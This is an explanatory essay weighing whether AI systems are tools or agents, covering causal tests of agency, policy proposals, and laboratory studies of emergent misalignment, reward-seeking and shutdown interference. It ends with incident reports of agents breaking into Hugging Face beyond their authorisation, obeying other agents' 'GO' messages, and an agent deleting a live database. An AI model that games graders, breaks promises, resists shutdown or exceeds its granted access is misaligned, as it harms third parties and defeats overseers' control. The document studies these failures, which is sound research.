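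The mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. The experimenters then put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and after repeated trials the mouse learns to go left. It is an agent because its policy changed in response to a change in the effects of its actions. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would have behaved identically until the experimenters moved the cheese. To apply the test, observers therefore have to change something, or work out what would happen if they did, rather than just watch what a system normally does.

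The table applies the test to three machines. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and trained systems in general, and the route planner is an additional case.

| System | Change in the effects of its actions | The finished system alone | The system together with its makers or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so not an agent | Designers who knew would have built it differently, so an agent |
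| Trained game player with fixed weights | The old way of winning now loses | Still plays for the old win, so not an agent | Retraining would produce a different player, so an agent |
| Route planner | Drivers now avoid whichever route it displays | Still displays the fastest route, so not an agent | The company would redesign it, so an agent |

The results in the third column are weak evidence of safety, because a game-playing system with fixed weights still beats people even though it would not adapt to new rules. Kenton and colleagues write that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

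Some game-playing programs also pass the test on their own. A program that searches through possible moves will change its play as soon as someone gives it new rules. A language model can sometimes do the same when a user describes a change in ordinary words, so having fixed weights doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

The route planner is harder to classify than the table suggests, because the same software can count as an agent or not depending on how an analyst describes traffic. When traffic slows one road, the planner recommends another. If the analyst treats the traffic report as an input, the planner's policy is always to pick the fastest route given the report. That policy has not changed, so the planner does not count as an agent. If the analyst instead treats traffic as part of how the choice of road leads to an arrival time, the effects of the planner's choices have changed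 and the planner has adapted, so it counts as an agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes this objection in general terms. The test depends on separating ordinary variables from "mechanisms", which determine how one variable affects another, but the definition does not specify what counts as a mechanism. The test can therefore give opposite answers for two equivalent descriptions of the mouse example. The paper also objects that the test gives a yes-or-no answer, although agency seems to come in degrees, and that it is too theoretical to apply in practice.

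Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their answers depend on which variables a modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that there are many plausible places to draw the boundary between nearly any agent and its surroundings. Someone who draws it around the thermostat sees a tool, but would see an agent if they included the engineers.

The test is more useful for the narrower question of whether an adviser would behave differently if people reacted differently to its advice. Social media companies use recommender systems to choose what each person sees. Critics worry that these systems learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because people with such opinions click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's real clicks, which would supposedly remove its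 incentive to change the user.

Kenton and colleagues showed that whether a recommender system influences people in a goal-directed way depends on where its user model comes from. If the company built the model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, a change in how content influences people would change the model's predictions, and so the recommendations. The system would then meet the causal test for goal-directed influence, even though it only suggests things to read. Leaving the final action to people therefore does not by itself make an adviser a tool.

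### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI systems to act with considerable independence while people stay in charge. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology they call "normal" can still be important.

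"AI as Normal Technology" presents the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. All three appear in the paper's view of AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Evidence against the prediction that people will keep control need not weaken the recommendation that they should.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that having a person approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight and list many others from existing engineering. An insurance company, for instance, could let its system pay small claims by itself, give it no access to other accounts, make its payments reversible for a day and stop it automatically if it pays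 out unusually large sums. One person might then supervise thousands of actions an hour. They predict that this kind of supervision will make up a growing share of human jobs.

They argue from history that people will have time to develop such controls. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

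They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

They also expect customers and regulators to punish poor control. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to remove people from decisions is especially strong.

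On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight Institute essay that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone gave it power. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips quickly would not get a more important job. But a system might behave well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that deception is "a mere engineering problem" and that AI can also help to detect it, but they do not show that detection will keep pace with deception.

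Critics have mostly attacked the forecast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about control. The slow spread of electricity shows how long factories take to reorganise, but it doesn't show whether we can control machines that look for ways around restrictions.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If it does, the supervisory jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor predict could also be automated, and the human supervisor would again be the slowest step. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to predict that chief executives would leave most of their big decisions to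 AI, and expresses doubt that "normal" is the right word for such a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They answered the complaint that their thesis was a tautology by saying that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. But some of their forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, they predicted in the original essay that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

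### What the authors added in 2026

In May 2026 the two published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* through the Knight Institute. The paper opposes measures such as restricting which models companies may release. They prefer resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery whatever the cause of the harm, and complain that governments have been reluctant to fund it.

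Two months later, Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to the forecast in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. Arthur Samuel had made a similar exception in the 1960s for a machine as complex as the brain. The condition makes the forecast easier to defend but less reassuring, because many people who fear a loss of control expect that kind of break.

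A more direct challenge came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presented its response as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

The incident fits their original argument in one respect, because it came to light during testing, before anyone had trusted those agents with an important job. But the 2025 essay placed the risks of AI mainly in deployment, not development. Here the damage to an outside company happened while the developer was still evaluating its system, so testing can protect the public only if the test itself is safe.

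In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI transformative but expect human institutions to limit how fast it changes society. They want alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, to be one of a broad set of defences.

They also plan to measure progress towards self-improving AI. In their first evaluations, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result applies only to the models they tested, so they intend to repeat the evaluations as models improve.

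### Keeping AI a tool by choice

Marc Andreessen dismissed alarm about AI on the grounds that it is a tool. Others use the word for a kind of AI they want the world to settle for, because they think the alternative could be catastrophic. They agree with Gwern that companies will build agents if left to themselves, and conclude that someone should stop or redirect those companies.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has the most detailed technical proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first is a world model, which produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The second answers questions by combining what the theories imply. The system would help scientists, assist research on safer AI and act as a guardrail that checks the actions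 agents propose.

Suppose an agent is about to run a command on a hospital's computers. The Scientist AI has three theories about what the command does.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Update with a known fault | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Command disables a safety alarm | 1% | 80% | 0.80% |

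The total risk is 1.34%, so the guardrail blocks the command if the hospital accepts no more than 1%. A system that relied only on its most likely theory would have reported a risk of 0.1% and allowed the command. This is why Bengio and colleagues insist that the system should track its own uncertainty.

Such a guardrail could check 600 actions an hour without ten reviewers, which partly answers the economic argument for agents. But the hospital would need a much stricter limit on the risk of each action when actions are frequent. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour takes 14,400 a day, and if each carries a 0.01% risk of harm, the hospital should expect between one and two harmful actions every day.

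Bengio and colleagues also respond to the argument that acting improves learning. They say a system can use its probabilities to design informative experiments without pursuing a goal itself, and researchers can then carry them out. This would work well for the alloy, where ten tests are enough, but less well for a robot that needs millions of attempts.

To keep the system from becoming an agent, they would train it towards a fixed objective that does not depend on its effects in the world, and have it answer some questions as if it did not exist. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that bring about the results they predict. If it instead estimates what would happen had it said nothing, influencing voters does not increase its reward. In terms of the causal test, the designers want a system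 whose answers would stay the same even if those answers affected the world differently.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But a real system would only approximate the ideal one, and they do not show how close it would have to be before people could rely on it.

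An owner could also turn a perfect Scientist AI into an agent by using the kind of simple "master" program that Jaan Tallinn had described in 2011, so the proposal depends on owners choosing not to. Bengio's group appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. The group hopes to persuade developers and governments to favour non-agentic systems.

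Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would rely more on law. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. What he calls "Tool AI" lacks at least one of the three. A program that is brilliant at predicting protein shapes still qualifies because it is neither general nor autonomous, and so does an autonomous car, because it only drives.

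This definition of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's, under which a self-driving car was an agent. A machine that acts can count as a tool if its abilities stay limited in some other way. The boundary is still blurred, because all three properties come in degrees. A general chatbot could also stop qualifying as a tool when a customer connects it to software that lets it act, even if the model stays the same.

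Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and to hold developers liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, even if the developers took care. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also call AI a tool, oppose attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. Aguirre's answer depends on the danger coming from the systems themselves, because wider access to a system nobody can control would not help anyone defend against it.

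## Laboratory experiments on trained models

Researchers can test part of the disagreement about whether AI systems are themselves dangerous. They change one thing about a model's training or instructions and watch what it does.

These experiments are most relevant to the obedience and no-goals claims, because they can show whether training produces behaviour nobody asked for and whether a model will pursue an outcome against the wishes of the people it works for. They reveal less about control, because a company can restrain a model that misbehaves in a laboratory.

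### Insecure code and hostile answers

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

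Betley's group called this "emergent misalignment" because training on one narrow task had produced unintended behaviour far outside that task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The researchers had chosen the questions, so the figure of a fifth does not indicate how often the model would turn hostile in ordinary conversation.

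Two controls narrow down the cause. When the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, the effect did not appear, so further training on code is not enough to produce it. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. In those examples the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but it was helping the user rather than sabotaging them.

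This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found support for this idea in GPT-4o. They identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters and that increased after fine-tuning on bad examples. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples undid most of the bad behavior.

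*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could fall back on a bad character as its safety training weakens. But the educational control counts against the simplest version of the second. If flawed code alone wore away safety training, it should have done so whatever reason the user gave for requesting it.

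Researchers found a similar result when studying reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by rigging a test. Training a model to do this can also make it misbehave on unrelated requests. Researchers can partly reduce this effect by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, but the model can still pick up unwanted habits.

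No example in the fine-tuning data told GPT-4o to praise the enslavement of humans. A company could check every example for hostile statements, find none, and still end up with a hostile model. Someone who holds the obedience claim can still say that the hostility came from what people put in, since Betley's group supplied the flawed code and the hostile characters came from the human writing that OpenAI had used to train the model.

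### Whom a model sides with

The no-goals claim is harder to test, because a model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose only goal is a high score will act alike whenever helping earns a high score. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily by reinforcement learning. In this training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks such as programming, and the scores serve as rewards.

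The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. This measure resembles the causal test for agency, since both depend on what a system would do if something about its situation were different. To apply it, the researchers had to change what a model "believed" about its grader, meaning information that the model both repeats and acts on.

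They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt. A capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on invented news articles, academic papers and company memos that described the preference as an established fact. The method works like this:

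1. Choose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, count how often each writes comprehensions, and subtract the second rate from the first.

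If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both used them 60% of the time, the gap would be zero, meaning that the model followed neither party more than the other. A negative gap would mean that it followed users more than the grader.

The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, so a model could not produce the result by copying examples from the documents. There were about 4,600 documents for each preference of each party. The researchers set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional European Union law on coding style, which they expected to matter least.

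They applied the method to several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a run that aimed only at making o3 more capable, before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow between early and late checkpoints, though the strength of this trend varied by evaluation. The gaps between the other parties stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

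#### Breaking a promise

Differences in coding style are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

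| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, whether that was honest or dishonest, and often wrote out this reasoning before it acted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports this pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

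The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not corrupt an honest model. Documents about a grader that rewarded finishing left this rate almost unchanged, while documents about a grader that rewarded honesty lowered it to 9%. On the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The gap between the late checkpoint's two rates matters most, because it shows how much that model's good behaviour depended on who was scoring it.

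#### Checking the measurement

Nobody knew in advance whom o3 would favor, so the researchers first tested their method on models they had trained to favor a particular party. These were three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively.

An early form of the method, which taught a model about only one party at a time, failed this check. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred Python comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Once the documents gave two parties opposing preferences, the method identified the correct party for all three models on a set of short Python tasks.

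Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less when Redwood trained Kimi K2.5 to cheat, but Redwood had also judged that this model learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These checks make it likely that the method measures something real, but the measurement is inexact, and the researchers could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The main results also concern programming, where a grader's presence is unusually obvious, and a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released had received safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

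#### Whether this is a goal

Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the study, explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) why reward-seeking differs from older examples of machines that score well in unintended ways. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the race, but it had no concept of a score or of anyone awarding it. A reward-seeking model works out what would score well and acts on that. It may therefore behave perfectly when it expects a grader to catch cheating, but cheat when it expects to get away with it.

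People who hold the no-goals claim could reply that the model still doesn't want anything, and the experiments can't refute them if "wanting" requires feelings or an inner life. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. But the second half of the no-goals claim is that a machine without aims cannot work against anyone. The late checkpoint broke its word to a supervisor when the grader seemed to reward doing so and kept its word when the grader seemed to reward honesty, and whether it had an inner life makes little difference to the supervisor.

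Reward-seeking also makes testing less informative. A reward-seeking model has a reason to do well on any safety test it recognises, so a good result does not show what it would do when nobody is scoring it. Hostility would make tests of an oracle less informative too, but a reward-seeking model need not be hostile.

### Why such a habit might spread

OpenAI did not deliberately train o3 to try to satisfy its grader. One explanation for this behaviour is that working out a grader's preferences helps in almost every task, while most other tricks help in only a few. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, formalised this idea and predicted that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

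Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called "trait selection decomposition". It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any tendency of a model, such as checking its work or looking for the grader. The framework predicts that making training more varied, while keeping the total amount fixed, will favour strategies that work across many environments.

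A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model has a special trick for each kind of task and also a rare habit of working out what the grader wants. In any one task, the trick starts with a weight of 100 and the habit with a weight of 1, and the model uses whichever has the larger weight more often. Each of 100 training sessions multiplies the weight of whatever helped by 1.1.

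| Training | Weight of each special trick at the end | Weight of the grader habit at the end | Which is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions on one kind of task | about 1,378,000 | about 13,800 | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 1 session on each of 100 kinds of task | 110 | about 13,800 | The habit, by about 125 to 1 |

Both rows have the same amount of training. In the second row, each trick gets only one boost, while the habit gets one in every session. The calculation assumes that a habit strengthened in one kind of task carries over fully to the others. If it carries over only a little, the advantage of variety shrinks or disappears.

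The prediction matters because developers usually add variety to make models more broadly useful and to stop them from relying on narrow tricks. Variety may replace many small, visible faults with one general habit that is harder to notice. The van der Weij group tested their framework on several training pipelines and models, and report that it held up. This supports using the framework to measure the pressures, but does not establish that variety caused the change in o3.

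Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. Few outsiders can study o3's intermediate checkpoints, but the Olmo checkpoints are public and vigji published the code and documents, so other researchers can check whether the model, its training or the replication accounts for the difference.

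### Disregarding instructions

The promise experiment involved a commitment the model had made itself. Other experiments test whether a model follows a plain order. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks the late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but doesn't indicate how often.

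In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a more systematic test. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In 79 of 100 trials, o3 interfered with the shutdown and carried on. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, that number fell to 7 of 100.

News reports presented the models' interference with shutdown in Palisade's tests as a machine fighting for survival. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, because Palisade had told them both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied every time. In a fuller paper, Palisade tested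 newer models and other wordings. Some models still interfered when told not to, though how often depended heavily on the wording.

The dispute weakens the idea that these models have a survival instinct. A model trained to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, like a missing file. But a system can do harm without a will to live, as the bottle factory in Norbert Wiener's example did when it ruined its owner. Operators can also have little confidence in an off switch that works reliably only when they have worded the instructions well.

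### Objections to the experiments

Many researchers think that studies of this kind read too much into odd behaviour. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such studies to attempts half a century earlier to teach apes human language. Some of those scientists had relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and seen meaning in gestures that had simpler explanations. Summerfield's group thought that research on "scheming", in which a model pretends to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others, was repeating these mistakes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported, with good reason, only that tests of leading models found behaviours "consistent with" scheming.

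The complaint about missing controls is strong against a single alarming transcript, but much weaker against the work of Betley's group or the o3 study. Betley's group compared flawed code with secure code and with the same kind of flawed code written for a good reason. The o3 study used matched documents and included a trial on models whose loyalty was known.

Critics also complain that researchers lead models into misbehaviour by giving them a goal, an obstacle and an obvious forbidden way round it. This can matter a lot. In the shutdown dispute, a change of wording removed the effect in some models. The same criticism applies to the promise test, because the model can finish its task only by breaking its word. But the early and late checkpoints were tested in the same scenario, and the same documents changed their behaviour by very different amounts. The scenario's design might therefore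 explain why a model breaks promises at all, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew during training.

Critics also say that a model in such a test may be role-playing. Its training data includes many stories about deceptive machines, and a contrived scenario can prompt it to continue one. Research on emergent misalignment partly supports this, since the best evidence suggests that the misalignment occurs because the model takes on a bad character. But a model that role-plays a saboteur while connected to a company's computers still sabotages the company. Role-play matters more when forecasting how models will behave, because a model that misbehaves only in scenarios that resemble fiction may behave well at work.

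A model may also misread what the researchers want. Højmark described a case from earlier research on scheming in which a model seemed to underperform on purpose. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to work out how the test was scored, and had often concluded that it was supposed to do badly. The apparent resistance would then have been a mistaken attempt to please, which makes scheming a less likely explanation in that case and reward-seeking a more likely one.

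OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it is being scored or supervised. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge that a player's character would not have. Metagaming can distort test results in either direction. A model might misbehave because it thinks a scenario is a puzzle, or behave well because it suspects that someone is checking. Critics of alarming results less often mention the second possibility, in which an artificial test can make a model look safer than it is.

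The hardest problem is inferring a model's motives from its text. Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they act, but a line about pleasing the grader may not reveal why the model acted. Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often does not match the final action and that a model can act on its beliefs without writing them down. In their tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%. They therefore measured changes in behaviour, which does not depend on the written reasoning.

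### Samuel's defence after the experiments

The experiments fit Arthur Samuel's account, in which any intentions a machine appears to have derive from those of its programmer. Betley's group chose the flawed code for training, and OpenAI chose to reward o3 for high scores.

The defence covers even behaviour that training never rewarded. Meinke argues that OpenAI surely did not reward its agents during training for breaking into Hugging Face, and that they broke in because training had taught them to pursue high scores in general. He infers this from how the agents behaved, without a full record of their training. If he is right, the break-in carried out a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, several steps removed from anything a person chose.

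But Samuel wanted to reassure people, and his argument does that only if the subsidiary intentions serve the programmer's own. OpenAI wanted good programs and used a grader as a stand-in for its judgement. The late checkpoint learned to follow the grader, even when, according to the documents, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite.

Researchers had anticipated some of these results. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2022 that training might produce reward-seeking, and Joe Carlsmith analysed the possibility at length the following year. They foresaw the general tendency, but not which model would show it, how strongly, or at what stage of training. Betley's result, by contrast, surprised experts in the field, as a survey before publication showed.

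Samuel had also expected a machine's makers to stay in control because they understood it. OpenAI built o3, wrote its training procedure and had access to every number inside it. Its researchers still had to write thousands of fictional documents, train copies of the model on them and observe how the copies behaved to find out whom the model would side with.

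## The record of AI agents in use

Agents outside the laboratory have real passwords and can delete real files, so their record is better evidence than experiments are about whether people keep control of them. The record is also relevant to the advice-only claim, because it shows how much work people hand over when they could ask for advice instead.

### From answering to acting

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take twenty hours, its time horizon is four hours, regardless of how long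 the model itself takes.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

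Models also do worse when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Real work is harder for models than METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as it was inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as it was inside Google. Models are completing longer tasks than before by both measures, but the benchmark figures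 are a poor guide to how much work a company can safely hand over.

There is less evidence about how often people delegate. Some comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses the company's model Claude to classify samples of its own conversations. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which a person handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39%. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, 77% of use was automation, in which the model did the work instead of helping a person do it. In ordinary conversations, however, collaborative use was slightly ahead of automation again by November 2025.

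These figures come from one company and are about a year old. They are evidence against the expectation that customers would be content with AI that only gives advice. They also affect what "keeping a person in charge" can mean, because someone who gives an agent a day's work can inspect the result but has not approved each step.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, the agent could use only one specified weakness, and any other approach would fail.

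OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on a virtual computer without internet access, although the agents could install software from a company server. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do.

Many of the exercises probably had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents stuck on exercises found a way to leave messages for one another on the software server. About 1,200 agents took part, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among those 198. Agents then found a way to reach the internet. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained private data and gained control of some servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

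The attack did not even help the agents cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag.

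METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Many agents had more than one motive. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few refused to join. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

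Some agents also treated messages from other agents as orders. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because its instructions covered the practice program but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, which may explain why they accepted such messages, but METR did not investigate this.

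METR's investigation is the best outside account of the incident, but it had serious limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to review them. They found that its reviews often reflected the point of view of the agent under review, so the account may be too favorable to the agents.

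### The deleted database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers cannot operate without the software.

In late April 2026 PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming product, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers can make mistakes safely. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. When the agent ran into a problem with its login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In about nine seconds, this erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

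The agent could do this because it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its job. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation.

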